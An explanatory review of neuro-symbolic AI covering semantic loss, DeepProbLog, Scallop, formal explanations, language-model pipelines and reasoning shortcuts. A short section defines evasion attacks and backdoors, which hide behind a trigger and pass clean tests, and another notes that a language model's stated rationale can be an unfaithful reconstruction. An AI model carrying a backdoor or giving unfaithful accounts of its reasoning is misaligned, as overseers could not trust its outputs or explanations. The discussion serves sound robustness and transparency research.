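# Neuro-symbolic AI: whether it is transparent, and whether it is robust by design

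## What neuro-symbolic systems are and what is claimed for them

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks with explicit symbolic knowledge. The neural network recognises things in raw data such as images, sound or text. The symbolic part, which may be a set of logical rules, a program or a knowledge base, reasons over what the network recognised, and together they produce the output. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car. A network estimates whether a dashcam image shows a pedestrian or a red light, and a written rule requires the car to stop if there is either.

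In this example, "pedestrian" and "red light" are concepts, which are named intermediate symbols that the network predicts from raw input. The rule is part of the symbolic program, which turns predicted concepts into an output. The integration layer connects the network to the program. It converts neural outputs into symbols and passes training signals back to the network. Grounding is the link between a symbol and the things in the world it should stand for. The rule does not supply that link, so "pedestrian" is only a label in the program until the network's detections match actual pedestrians.

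The usual argument for combining neural networks with symbolic logic is that each is strong roughly where the other is weak. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, object that deep learning needs large amounts of the right data, doesn't justify its outputs, and produces models that experts in the field of application can neither understand nor modify. A person can read a logical rule, correct it and apply it to a new case, but it is impractical to write pixel-by-pixel rules that recognize a 7 in every handwriting. Sheth, Roy and Gaur (2023), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, compare neural networks to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's System 1, which turns raw perception into symbols, and symbolic methods to his System 2, which deliberates with background knowledge.

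Researchers also hope that explicit logic will allow smaller models and less training data. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a research hypothesis. For example, a plain network that must output the sum of two handwritten digits has to learn addition from examples, while a network combined with an addition rule only has to recognise the digits. *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms* (Richards, Yaros and colleagues, 2025) compared neuro-symbolic systems with purely neural ones and found better data efficiency mostly in reasoning tasks where some answers are much rarer than others in the training data.

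Researchers disagree about which systems count as neuro-symbolic. Delvecchio, Molfetta and Moro (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence*, examine 172 papers from 2017 to 2024 on language processing and computer vision, and complain that researchers often apply the label to methods without any structured symbolic framework. They reserve it for networks integrated with components such as solvers, logical rules or schemas of states and actions. A broad definition could include most of machine learning. Pryor and Getoor (2025), in *Neural-Symbolic Architectural Axioms of Integration*, observe that even an ordinary image-recognition network has assumptions about neighbouring pixels built into its architecture. The narrower definition is more useful here because claims about readable rules apply only to systems that contain rules.

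Neuro-symbolic systems differ mainly in where they use symbolic knowledge. In *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026) sort them into three families: those that use the knowledge to guide training, those that use it to shape the network's architecture, and those that keep it in an explicit reasoning system that receives the network's outputs. Language models that call solvers or proof checkers form a fourth family.

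Whether the rules still apply once the system is in use matters a great deal for trust. Marra and colleagues distinguish between encouraging compliance and enforcing it. A soft constraint is a rule that only adds a penalty during training when it is violated, so it can be traded off against other goals. A hard constraint is a rule that every output of the running system must satisfy.

### Knowledge in the training loss

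Training adjusts a network's internal weights to lower a number, the loss, which measures how far the outputs lie from the desired ones. The simplest way to bring in a rule is to add a second number that grows when the outputs break it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, derived such a term from a set of axioms and named it semantic loss. Suppose a network outputs a probability pᵢ for each of several yes-or-no statements, and α is a logical rule about those statements. Up to a constant factor, the semantic loss is

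L(α, p) = −log Σ P(s), summed over every assignment s that satisfies α.

An assignment s makes each statement true or false. P(s) is the product of pᵢ for each statement that is true in s and 1 − pᵢ for each that is false. The sum is therefore the probability that an assignment drawn at random from the network's output probabilities obeys the rule.

Suppose a traffic-light detector outputs 0.8 for "red" and 0.3 for "green", and the rule is that a light is never both. Of the four possible assignments, only the one with both labels true breaks the rule, and its probability is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24. The other three have a total probability of 0.76, so the loss is −log 0.76, or about 0.27 with natural logarithms. If the network lowers "green" to 0.05, the loss falls to about 0.04. The designer multiplies this loss by a chosen weight and adds it to the ordinary loss.

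Xu and colleagues trained a simple network to recognise handwritten digits, with labels for only 100 images. Its accuracy rose from 78.46% to 98.38% when they added the rule that exactly one of the ten digit outputs must be true, which let the network learn from unlabelled images as well. They also trained networks to find shortest paths on a four-by-four grid. Adding the rule that the output must form a valid path raised the share of valid paths on test data from 6.99% to 69.89%. In another task, ranking all four kinds of sushi by preference, the share of valid rankings rose from 2.72% to 55.28%.

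Semantic loss encourages a network to follow a rule but does not guarantee that it will. About 30% of the path outputs and 45% of the orderings still violated a rule that had been present throughout training. The loss is not used after training, so nothing checks the network's output.

Logic Tensor Networks also build logic into training, but they use a richer logic that can express general statements such as "if u is a friend of v, then v is a friend of u". Neural networks supply the degree to which a relation like friendship holds, as a number between 0 and 1, and the logical connectives become arithmetic. In one common choice, which *logLTN* (2023) sets out, "not a" has the value 1 − a, "a and b" has the value ab, and "a or b" has the value a + b − ab. *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020) lets the designer choose the operators for each connective and quantifier. Training searches for weights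 that make the whole knowledge base as true as possible. *NeuPSL* (2022), which presents a related system, describes this as learning under first-order logic constraints relaxed into a loss function, and *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-Symbolic Computing* (2022) classifies the whole group as "semantic regularization".

The arithmetic can give different values to statements that mean the same thing in logic. If A has the value 0.5, the product rule gives 0.5 for "A" but 0.25 for "A and A". Xu and colleagues object to fuzzy relaxations because they make the training signal depend on how a rule is written. Semantic loss avoids this problem by always giving logically equivalent rules the same loss. With either method, whether semantic loss or a Logic Tensor Network, the trained network ordinarily answers without a reasoner, and the rules affect its answers only through their influence on its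 weights during training.

### Knowledge in the network's structure

A designer can also build rules into the structure of a neural network. Pryor and Getoor give an early example, Towell and Shavlik's Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks from 1994. A rule of the form "if A and B, then C" becomes a hidden unit with incoming connections from A and B and an outgoing connection to C. The designer uses the rules only once, to set up the network. Training can then change the connection weights until the unit no longer computes the original rule, and the network does no symbolic reasoning when it runs.

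Logical Neural Networks, which IBM researchers introduced in 2020, match the network's structure more closely to the logic. Each neuron corresponds to part of a formula and computes a weighted, real-valued version of "and", "or" or "not". Training keeps the weights within limits meant to preserve the connective's logical behaviour. Running the network amounts to evaluating the formulas, so the rules are applied during use, although the learned weights determine how much each condition counts. Designs in this family differ in whether they apply rules during use, and a description such as "the architecture encodes domain knowledge" does not show whether a particular design does.

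### An explicit reasoner fed by the network

DeepProbLog, by Manhaeve and colleagues, keeps the rules as a program that runs at every prediction. It extends ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts carry probabilities, by adding the neural predicate, a fact whose probability comes from a neural network. The standard demonstration adds two handwritten digits from MNIST, a widely used collection of digit images. One line of code attaches a digit-recognising network to the program, and another defines the sum of images X and Y as Z if X shows the digit N1, Y shows the digit N2, and Z equals N1 + N2.

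For an input x, the system computes a probability for every possible output y. van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, give the general formula for systems of this type. With z for a complete assignment of concepts, it reads

P(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) · [the rules derive y from z], summed over all concept assignments z.

The square bracket equals 1 if the rules lead from z to y and 0 otherwise. The calculation adds up the probabilities of all combinations of concepts that yield y.

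Suppose the network assigns the first image a probability of 0.8 of being a 3 and 0.2 of being an 8, and the second image 0.9 of being a 5 and 0.1 of being a 6. Four pairs are possible:

| First digit | Second digit | Probability of the pair | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 9 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 13 |
| 8 | 6 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 14 |

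The most probable answer is 8, at 0.72, and every sum outside the table has probability zero. With these particular digits, only one pair produces each sum, so there are no probabilities to add. If the second image were a 5 with probability 0.9 and a 0 with probability 0.1, then 3 + 5 and 8 + 0 would both give 8, and the probability of 8 would be 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74.

Multiplying 0.8 by 0.9 assumes that the two digits are independent given the images. According to van Krieken and colleagues, most systems of this type assume independence because it makes the calculation fast. Marra and colleagues argue that independence is a modelling choice and that other neuro-symbolic systems do not assume it.

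The same calculation carries the training signal backwards. The training data consist of pairs of images labelled only with their correct sum. Suppose the correct sum in the example is 8. Raising the probability that the first image is a 3 raises the probability of the answer 8 at a rate of 0.9, because that is the probability that the second image is a 5. Raising the probability of a 2 also helps, but only at a rate of 0.1, the probability that the second image is a 6. Raising the probability of an 8 has no effect, because the second image has no chance of being a 0. The integration layer passes these rates to the network, and the usual training procedure uses them to adjust the weights. The network thus learns to produce the right sums, which may or may not mean that it has learned to recognise the digits.

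To answer a query, a trained DeepProbLog system selects the relevant rules, runs the network on the images, and evaluates the resulting formula with a compiled circuit of additions and multiplications. The rules are hard, meaning that every answer follows correctly from some combination of predicted concepts. The system will therefore add the predicted digits correctly, but the network may have misread them. One attraction of keeping the program separate is that the designer can change it without changing the network. Manhaeve and colleagues extend the digit adder to numbers of several digits with no additional training.

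Semantic loss and DeepProbLog both compute a weighted model count, the total probability of all assignments that meet a logical condition, and *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) treats them together for that reason. If α is the condition "the two digits add up to 8", then semantic loss has the same form as −log P(8), the quantity that DeepProbLog minimises when it trains on that example. After training, DeepProbLog still computes the count and gives it as its answer, whereas semantic loss uses the count only as a penalty during training.

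Exact counting takes a lot of computation when there are many combinations. No efficient general method is known for this class of problems, and compiling the rules into a circuit can make the circuit exponentially large. Scallop, a later language for the same purpose, trades exactness for speed. *Scallop* (2023) describes it as an extension of Datalog, a rule language with roots in database research, and evaluates it on eight applications that range from image and video processing to planning. Richards and colleagues explain that Scallop can restrict the calculation to the k most probable proofs of each answer, where a proof is one combination of concepts that leads to that answer. With k = 1, the variant above would count 3 + 5 and ignore 8 + 0, giving the answer 8 a probability of 0.72 instead of the exact 0.74. Scallop also applies the rules when the system is in use, but with approximate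 probabilities.

NeurASP connects neural outputs to answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which each solution is a set of facts consistent with the rules. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (2025) groups it with DeepProbLog and Scallop as a neural probabilistic logic programming language, and notes that all three assume independent symbols. In all three, the logic program remains part of the running system.

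### Language models that call solvers and proof checkers

A large language model can serve as the neural part of a neuro-symbolic system. In the pipelines that Sheth and colleagues describe, the model splits a question into tasks, passes each task to a suitable symbolic tool, such as a mathematics engine or a search tool, and turns the results into prose. Marra and colleagues cite two newer forms: AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for mathematical proof, and agents that combine language models with checkers based on Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify.

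The symbolic tool operates while the system is in use. A proof checker, for example, rejects any proof with an invalid step, but it can check only what it receives. Sheth and colleagues point out that the language model's understanding of the query limits the whole pipeline, and a solver will return a correct solution to a badly translated problem. A checker imposes a hard constraint only if every output must pass through it, which is not the case for a tool that the model may call or skip. "Shielding" also imposes a hard constraint, using an explicit layer that checks the actions an AI agent proposes and blocks or repairs those that break a formal specification.

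### What transparency, trustworthiness and robustness mean

A system is transparent to the extent that people can inspect how it gets from an input to an output. An explanation is an account of why the system produced a given output, and it is faithful if it describes the computation that produced that output. Plausible explanations are easy to construct afterwards, and Delvecchio and colleagues warn against confusing methods in which rules constrain the output as it forms with "post-inference" methods, which reconstruct a believable line of reasoning once the output exists.

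Some definitions of interpretability almost guarantee that neuro-symbolic systems will rank above purely neural ones. Richards and colleagues rank a system as more interpretable if it has an intermediate representation and a trace of how it reached its answer, and conclude that neuro-symbolic systems will "naturally" do better. A system can meet this standard even if the symbols in its trace don't mean what their names suggest.

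Trustworthiness is a broader notion, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) defines by a list of characteristics: validity and reliability, safety, security and resilience, accountability and transparency, explainability and interpretability, privacy, and fairness. Transparency and security are separate items on that list, so a system can meet one without meeting the other. Arguments for neuro-symbolic AI often group both under trust and infer security from transparency.

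Robustness also needs dividing into two kinds. Natural robustness means maintaining performance under noise, corruption or changes in data that nobody intended to be harmful, such as fog on a camera lens. Adversarial robustness means maintaining performance against someone who chooses inputs or training data to cause a failure. Corallo and colleagues stress that natural robustness does not imply adversarial robustness, because an attacker, unlike random noise, searches for a model's weak spots.

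Two kinds of attack recur in the experiments. An evasion attack slightly changes an input at the time of use to cause a wrong output. In most of the image tests by Richards and colleagues, an attacker with full knowledge of the system, including its symbolic part, could change each pixel's value by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In the notation of Corallo and colleagues, f is the trained model, x is a clean input with correct label y, and τ(x) is the same input with the trigger added. A successful backdoor gives f(x) = y and f(τ(x)) = the attacker's target. The first equation makes backdoors hard to notice, because tests on clean data don't reveal them.

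Studies use "attack success rate" to mean different things. Richards and colleagues define it as the share of the original accuracy that the attack removes, so a fall from 90% to 45% counts as 50% success. A study of targeted backdoors may instead measure how often the trigger produces the attacker's chosen label, and a model can lose much of its accuracy without ever producing that label.

An attack surface is the set of points at which an attacker can influence a system. The attack surface of a plain image classifier includes its inputs, training data and weights. A neuro-symbolic system adds the rules, any facts the rules use, and the integration layer.

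### Two claims

Marconato and colleagues call neuro-symbolic AI one of the most promising routes to reliable and trustworthy AI because, they say, it makes every decision traceable to well-defined concepts, although most of their survey is about how this fails. Sheth and colleagues expect symbolic structures to make systems transparent to end users and therefore more dependable where safety is at stake, but the evidence they report is thin. In a mental-health application, experts' satisfaction with the answers reached 70% for a closely coupled neuro-symbolic pipeline, against 47% for looser pipelines built on language models such as text-davinci-003, a GPT-3-generation model. This doesn't show that the experts understood how the system produced its answers. Marra and colleagues are more cautious and call neuro-symbolic models typically "interpretable by design" only if the symbolic reasoning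 stays limited in complexity and the symbols mean the same thing in the neural and symbolic parts.

The claim about transparency is that a neuro-symbolic system deserves more trust than a plain neural network because people can trace its outputs through named concepts and explicit rules.

Corallo and colleagues report that people often consider neuro-symbolic systems "robust-by-design", meaning that the architecture itself makes them resist attack without added defences. The usual reason given is that symbolic rules prevent inconsistent outputs.

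The claims of transparency and robustness cannot hold equally for all four families. Marra and colleagues note that a network trained with semantic loss has no symbolic reasoning to trace when it runs. It also has no rule that could stop a manipulated output. Both claims are most likely to hold for systems like DeepProbLog and Scallop, which turn the raw input into readable concepts and apply the rules to them every time they produce an answer.

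## What the symbolic part explains and what it leaves unexplained

The argument that neuro-symbolic systems are transparent is that people can inspect both the concepts and the rules they use. The network outputs named concepts, so a person can see what it recognised in the input. The program then derives the output from those concepts by explicit rules, so the person can follow the derivation. Someone who finds a wrong concept can correct it and run the rules again. People can also audit the rules before the system makes any decisions.

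Researchers disagree about how far this argument goes. Michel–Delétie and Sarker (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic methods for Trustworthy AI*, hold that symbolic systems don't share the opacity of neural models, and that combining the two is a way to benefit from this. Paul, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI*, argue that the neural part remains a black box and that its interactions with the symbolic part make the whole system harder to understand. Both views are partly right, because some steps of the argument are stronger than others.

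### One decision, from image to action

Suppose the self-driving car with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light" works like DeepProbLog, so that the rule runs on every image. For one dashcam image, the network gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.05. The program treats the two as independent and adds up the combinations that require a stop: a red light alone (0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855), a red light with a pedestrian (0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045), and a pedestrian alone (0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005). The total is 0.905, and the car stops because the controller brakes whenever the total is above 0.5.

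| Step | What a person can inspect | Does this explain the step faithfully? |
|---|---|---|
| From image to concepts | The probabilities 0.9 and 0.05 | No. They are the network's real outputs, but they don't show how it arrived at them |
| From concepts to the probability of stopping | The rule and the three products | Yes, by construction |
| From probability to braking | The threshold of 0.5 | Yes, if the controller uses no other information |

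The explanation of the second, symbolic step is faithful by construction because it is a record of the calculation. Marra and colleagues claim only that such an explanation is faithful to the symbolic computation, and say that it does not explain how the network produced its symbols.

A faithful record can still omit some of the reasons for a conclusion. If Scallop ran the same rule and kept only the most probable proof, it would use the red light, return 0.9, and discard the proof involving the pedestrian. The record would accurately describe this approximate calculation, but an engineer reading it would not learn that the network had also found weak evidence of a person in the road.

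Suppose the light was green and the network mistook a lorry's brake light for a red traffic light. An engineer reviewing the incident can set "red light" to 0 and run the rule again. The probability of stopping falls to 0.05 and the car would have driven on, so the engineer knows the error was in the network rather than the rule. If the car had failed to stop for a cyclist, with both concepts correctly at zero, the error would be in the rule, which doesn't mention cyclists. An ordinary network that maps images directly to braking gives the engineer no comparable way to tell a mistake in perception from a mistake in policy.

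Correction works here because the concepts are the only route from the image to the action. Marra and colleagues compare this arrangement to concept bottleneck models, which first predict a set of concepts named by people and then compute the answer from them. If a designer adds a second route, for example by passing some of the network's internal values straight to the controller, correcting a concept may no longer change the action, and the trace covers only part of the decision.

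Correcting a concept repairs only one output, and the network will misclassify the next lorry in the same way unless someone trains it further. Marra and colleagues suggest using the corrections for this training. They add that users must be able to understand the concepts and act on them. Their position paper doesn't measure how often people find the wrong concept or how much their corrections help. A reviewer also needs to know the right answer and have time to enter it, which is realistic for a medical image or an accident report but not for a car in traffic.

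None of this applies to a car whose designers used the rule only in the training loss. Such a network may output probabilities for "red light", "pedestrian" and "stop" side by side. Setting "red light" to 0 then leaves "stop" unchanged, because the network did not compute one from the other. An engineer could still quote the rule to explain why the car braked, but the rule was not part of the computation, so the explanation would be a rationalisation. The engineer can check whether the three outputs are consistent with the rule, which is a useful test of the outputs but doesn't explain them.

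### What remains inside the network

How much a trace explains depends on how much of the reasoning is in the rules. Delvecchio and colleagues describe a 2024 system by Dong and colleagues that detects misinformation combining text and images. Neural networks estimate whether the image has been manipulated, whether it is inconsistent with the text, and whether it comes from another context. A logical rule then classifies the post as fake if any of these is true. The rule is easy to check, but the harder judgements, such as whether an image has been manipulated, come from the networks without an explanation. The system still shows a fact-checker which of the possible problems to look into, which a bare verdict of "fake" would not.

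The concept names in a rule may not describe exactly what the rule tests. NeSyFOLD, another system in the survey by Delvecchio and colleagues, learns rules from an image classifier. It records which of the classifier's filters (small pattern detectors inside the network) are active for each image, derives rules about which combinations of active filters indicate which class, and only then names the filters. A rule might read "if bed and lamp, then bedroom", but it tests whether two filters are active. The names "bed" and "lamp" are interpretations of those filters, which may also respond to other things.

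Such cases show why Marra and colleagues call a system "interpretable by design" only if the meanings of its concepts are shared and its reasoning is bounded. If the meanings diverge, the trace still records the calculation accurately but misleads anyone who reads the concept names in their ordinary sense. This can happen through training alone, when a network learns concepts with unintended meanings, or because an attacker has tampered with the system. The derivation looks valid in both cases.

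Researchers need separate methods to find out how the network arrived at a symbol. Marra and colleagues point to research on finding circuits, which are small groups of connected units that carry out an identifiable part of a network's computation, and on training a more readable model to stand in for the original. Researchers can also apply these methods to purely neural systems, so they are not an advantage of the neuro-symbolic design. The design may still make them easier to use, because an investigator can ask only why the network detected a red light, whereas with a plain network they would have to explain the whole braking decision.

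### How much reasoning a person can follow

The condition of bounded complexity is reasonable but hard to apply, because Marra and colleagues do not say where the bound lies. A derivation can grow quickly, as it does in DeepProbLog's digit adder. Only nine pairs of digits add up to 8, but 10,000 pairs of four-digit numbers (counting leading zeros) add up to 9,999, and the exact probability of that answer is a sum over all of them. A programmer can still check the program, which is a few lines long, but nobody would read 10,000 products to see why the system gave a particular answer. In practice a person would look at the most probable combination, which is only a summary of the derivation.

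Auditing the rules is a different task from reading a derivation, and either can be feasible without the other. Michel–Delétie and Sarker distinguish local explanations, which account for the output on one input, from global explanations, which describe the model's general behavior. A short rule set gives a global explanation of the symbolic part even if its derivations are long. In a knowledge base with thousands of interacting rules, the derivation of a single decision may use only five of them and be easy to read, even if no auditor can predict what the whole set implies.

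This condition is also in some tension with one of the reasons for using symbolic tools. Marra and colleagues recommend combinatorial solvers because they can handle problems with millions of variables, which no human can. A solver's answer can be correct, and another program may be able to verify it, even if nobody can follow how the solver reached it. Verification gives a person grounds to rely on the answer, but it does not provide transparency in the sense of letting them inspect the path from input to output.

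A readable rule set may still be wrong. Marra and colleagues warn that a model can provably satisfy its formal specification and still fail to do what the user intended. An auditor who reads the car's rule can notice that it omits cyclists, but only by using knowledge of traffic that the system does not contain.

### Formal explanations

A long derivation usually contains much that made no difference to the result. Paul and colleagues developed a method that removes the irrelevant parts and continues the explanation down to individual pixels. It builds on abductive explanations, which pick out a part of the input that is enough, on its own, to fix the output. Let κ be the function that a system computes, let v be an input with features v₁, v₂ and so on (the pixels of an image, for instance), and let c = κ(v) be the output. An abductive explanation is a set X of features such that

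for every possible input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = c,

and no smaller set contained in X has this property. Someone could change all the pixels outside X in any way and the output would stay the same.

The method works backwards from the output. It first finds the concepts that were enough to produce the answer under the rules, and then finds the pixels that were enough to produce each of those concepts. In one of Paul and colleagues' examples, the system reads two handwritten binary numbers, 000 and 101, one image per digit, and answers that the first is not greater than the second. If the digits of the first number are a, b and c, and those of the second are x, y and z, the rule for "greater" is

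4a + 2b + c > 4x + 2y + z.

A solver assumes that this inequality holds and searches for the smallest set of digit readings that contradicts it. The readings a = 0 and x = 1 are enough, because the first number can then be at most 3 and the second must be at least 4. The answer does not depend on the other four images. Marabou, a program that proves properties of neural networks, then identifies pixels in the images of a and x that are enough for the network to read them as 0 and 1.

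The same reasoning applies to the car. If the network detects a red light, that alone is enough for a stop, so the explanation doesn't mention that there is no pedestrian. If the car drives on, the explanation must include both the absence of a red light and the absence of a pedestrian.

Paul and colleagues tested the method on six small tasks, comparing systems written in Scallop with plain convolutional networks. In the hardest task, an image shows a five-by-five grid with a Pacman figure, a flag and eight ghosts, and the system outputs the length of the shortest path to the flag that avoids the ghosts. The researchers also used SHAP, a widely used method that estimates how much each feature contributed to an output but gives no guarantee. For the Pacman task, the averages were as follows:

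| Explanation method | Share of pixels in the explanation | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise, with a guarantee for all inputs | 16.2% | 8 minutes |
| Stepwise, with a guarantee only for similar inputs | 10.3% | 10 minutes |
| Stepwise, with SHAP for the network | 17.3% | 1 second |
| SHAP on the whole neuro-symbolic system | 4.6% | 20 hours 45 minutes |
| SHAP on the plain network | 70.4% | 5 minutes |

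The stepwise explanations involved an average of between four and five of the 25 grid cells, or about 18%. A person can look at that many cells and see why the path can't be shorter, whereas an explanation that includes 70% of the pixels narrows down very little. Among these studies, this result is the clearest experimental support for the transparency claim. It comes from separating the rules from the network, so that the rules determine which cells matter before anyone has to analyse the network.

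The comparison is not quite even, though. The plain networks were too large for Marabou to analyse in a reasonable time, so they were explained only with the approximate method. They were also less accurate on the Pacman task, at 89% on test data against 100% for the Scallop system. The size of an explanation is also a poor measure of its quality. Running SHAP on the whole neuro-symbolic system gave the smallest explanations, but Paul and colleagues report that these were scattered across the image and made no sense. They based this on their own inspection of examples, and no outside participants judged any of the explanations.

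The networks that could be analysed formally were tiny. The digit reader had two hidden layers of ten units each, and the Pacman network had a single layer of 128. The method also requires each concept to come from a separate input, such as one image per digit or one grid cell per symbol. A car's network that detects both pedestrians and traffic lights in the same image does not meet this requirement, so its explanations may include unnecessary pixels.

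Most decisions also have more than one correct explanation. Marabou's search removes pixels one at a time and keeps those it cannot remove, so the result depends on the order in which it tries them. If the search starts at the top of an image, most surviving pixels lie near the bottom. Paul and colleagues chose an order that removes dark pixels and those near the edges first, which gives explanations that look more natural to people. The guarantee holds for any order, but the choice affects which pixels a reader will think the network relied on.

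Formal explanations add a precise statement of what was sufficient for the output, covering both the network and the rules, but they don't describe the network's internal calculation. A person may learn that certain pixels guarantee that the network classifies an image as a 1, but not what features the network computes from those pixels, or whether it would recognise a 1 in someone else's handwriting.

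### When the neural part is a language model

A language model can give a fluent account of its own reasons, which a digit recogniser cannot do. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev, 2026) explains why an auditor should treat such an account differently from a symbolic trace. The paper deals with quality management in drug manufacturing, where a company must investigate every deviation from its procedures, such as a contaminated raw material, in a prescribed order with prescribed approvals.

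In the proposed design, a formal process model determines the next activity, and the language model carries it out. When the activity is to classify a deviation's severity, an intermediate layer gives the language model the case description, the relevant procedures and data on earlier cases. The answer must be "minor", "major" or "critical", and "critical" requires the company to notify the regulator. The layer checks the answer against these requirements. If a check fails, the layer prompts the language model again and specifies which requirement the answer violated.

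An auditor who examines the case afterwards can see from the process model's record why the classification took place at that point, and this record is faithful by construction. The layer's validation record shows whether the answer met the formal requirements. However, the only source for why the language model chose "major" over "critical" is its own rationale, which Rombach and colleagues describe as a reconstruction after the fact that may not match the model's internal computation. They cite a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues on unfaithful explanations in chain-of-thought prompting, where a model writes out its reasoning before it answers.

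The faithful records can be complete and correct even when the decision is wrong. Rombach and colleagues give the example of a severity classification that has the right format but is factually incorrect. The process model can confirm that the classification took place and that its type was valid, but not that the judgement was right. Here, the part of the record that there is least reason to consider faithful concerns what matters most to a patient.

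Rombach and colleagues propose labeling each part of an explanation as either guaranteed by the system's structure or only a best effort. The labels would stop readers from trusting the language model's prose just because they trust the process record. The proposal is part of a research agenda, and Rombach and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that the wider design is practical.

### How often researchers test the explanations

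Rombach and colleagues also write that only 28% of neuro-symbolic publications deal with explainability, a figure from a systematic review by Colelough and Regli (2025), *Neuro-Symbolic AI in 2024*. A paper could count towards that share by proposing an explainable system without testing whether its explanations were faithful or whether anyone understood them, so the share that measured explainability may be much lower.

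Michel–Delétie and Sarker searched leading AI conferences from 2021 and 2022 for neuro-symbolic work with trustworthiness as a central aim, and found 54 papers. All but two were about interpretability. The survey excluded papers that were mainly about robustness, so the count doesn't show how much work exists on that subject. Sixteen of the papers learned readable rules or decision trees from data. Among 34 of the others, 24 built the explanation into the system, eight added it afterwards, and two were hard to classify.

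That balance favours the transparency claim, since a built-in explanation has a better chance of being faithful. But Michel–Delétie and Sarker report that papers seldom assess how well their explanations match the actual decision process, and that a reader usually has to understand a method in depth to judge this. They also found no common measure of explainability for comparing methods. The evaluations that Delvecchio and colleagues surveyed have a related weakness, because researchers often test a new method on synthetic data and toy tasks designed around its features.

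Tests with people are rarer still. Michel–Delétie and Sarker name five papers with user studies among the 54. The systems in those papers identify fake news from the way it spreads, diagnose illnesses through dialogue, fill gaps in knowledge graphs, explain an agent's choices using concepts the user supplies, and add rules to an otherwise ordinary deep network. Michel–Delétie and Sarker do not report the results, and they note that such studies follow no standard design. Even with the results, five studies of such different systems would provide little evidence about whether people understand a derivation from a program like DeepProbLog's.

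Michel–Delétie and Sarker cite two studies of other kinds of AI that give reasons for caution about explanations. In one, explanations helped novices work with an AI system but did not necessarily help experts. In the other, people decided faster but less accurately when the system provided explanations. Michel–Delétie and Sarker also warn that explanations can make people accept a system more readily even when the explanations are not very useful.

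*Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) argues that neuro-symbolic methods are promising because symbols could serve as a common language between people and AI systems. It also cites an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 370 experiments on collaboration between people and AI. On average, the combination performed worse than the better of the two alone, and losses were more likely in decision tasks than in creative ones. The analysis did not concern neuro-symbolic explanations, and a person who can correct a named concept may do better than one who can only accept or reject an answer. But correcting concepts well depends on being able to tell when the network is wrong, and a readable trace does not guarantee that ability.

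## Reasoning shortcuts, where the answers are right and the symbols are wrong

Most neuro-symbolic systems learn their concepts without concept labels. The digit adder trains on pairs of images labelled with their sum, and the self-driving car trains on dashcam images labelled with the correct action. Labelling every digit or pedestrian would be expensive, so the network has to infer the concepts from the final labels and the rules. Sometimes several sets of concepts fit both equally well. A reasoning shortcut is a solution that predicts the right labels and obeys the rules, but uses concepts that don't mean what their names suggest.

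Suppose the car's network reports "red light" whenever an image shows a red light or a pedestrian, and never reports "pedestrian". The rule requires a stop in both cases, so the car always stops when it should, even if the training images cover every combination of lights and pedestrians. But when the car stops for a pedestrian crossing on a green light, the trace gives a red light as the reason.

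*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) describes what could happen if engineers reused such a network in an autonomous ambulance. The ambulance has one extra rule, which lets it pass red lights in an emergency. A pedestrian steps into the road, the network outputs "red light" and "no pedestrian", and the ambulance drives on. Both sets of rules are sensible, and nobody could have found the fault by watching how the original car behaved. A shortcut therefore makes it unsafe to change the program and keep the network, although being able to do so is one of the attractions of systems like DeepProbLog. Ordinary training is enough to cause this fault, though an attacker might also corrupt concepts in a similar way on purpose.

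### Mappings that fit every label

Marconato and colleagues define a reasoning shortcut as an unintended optimum of the training objective. Training a system like DeepProbLog means maximising the average log-probability of the correct labels,

L = (1/N) Σ log P(y | x), summed over the N training examples.

A shortcut assigns concepts to inputs in a way that maximizes L but does not match the true concepts. Longer training can't fix it, because L is already at its maximum.

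The definition is easier to work with if the network always reports the same concepts for the same true concepts. Let g be the true concepts in an input, let α(g) be the concepts that the network reports, and let β be the function by which the rules turn concepts into a label. The network has learned a shortcut if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the training data, but α(g) ≠ g for at least one g.

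In the car example, α turns "pedestrian, no red light" into "red light, no pedestrian", and β gives "stop" for both.

A small case shows how this can happen with complete data. Each input consists of two images, each showing a 0 or a 1, and the label is their XOR, which is 1 if the two digits differ and 0 if they are the same. One network reads each image separately. It could read both digits correctly, or it could read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0:

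| True digits | Correct label | Digits after the swap | Label after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The labels are the same in every row. The only other mappings read every digit as 0 or every digit as 1, and both fail because they always give the label 0. Two mappings therefore fit the data, and one of them is wrong about every digit. More examples would not rule it out.

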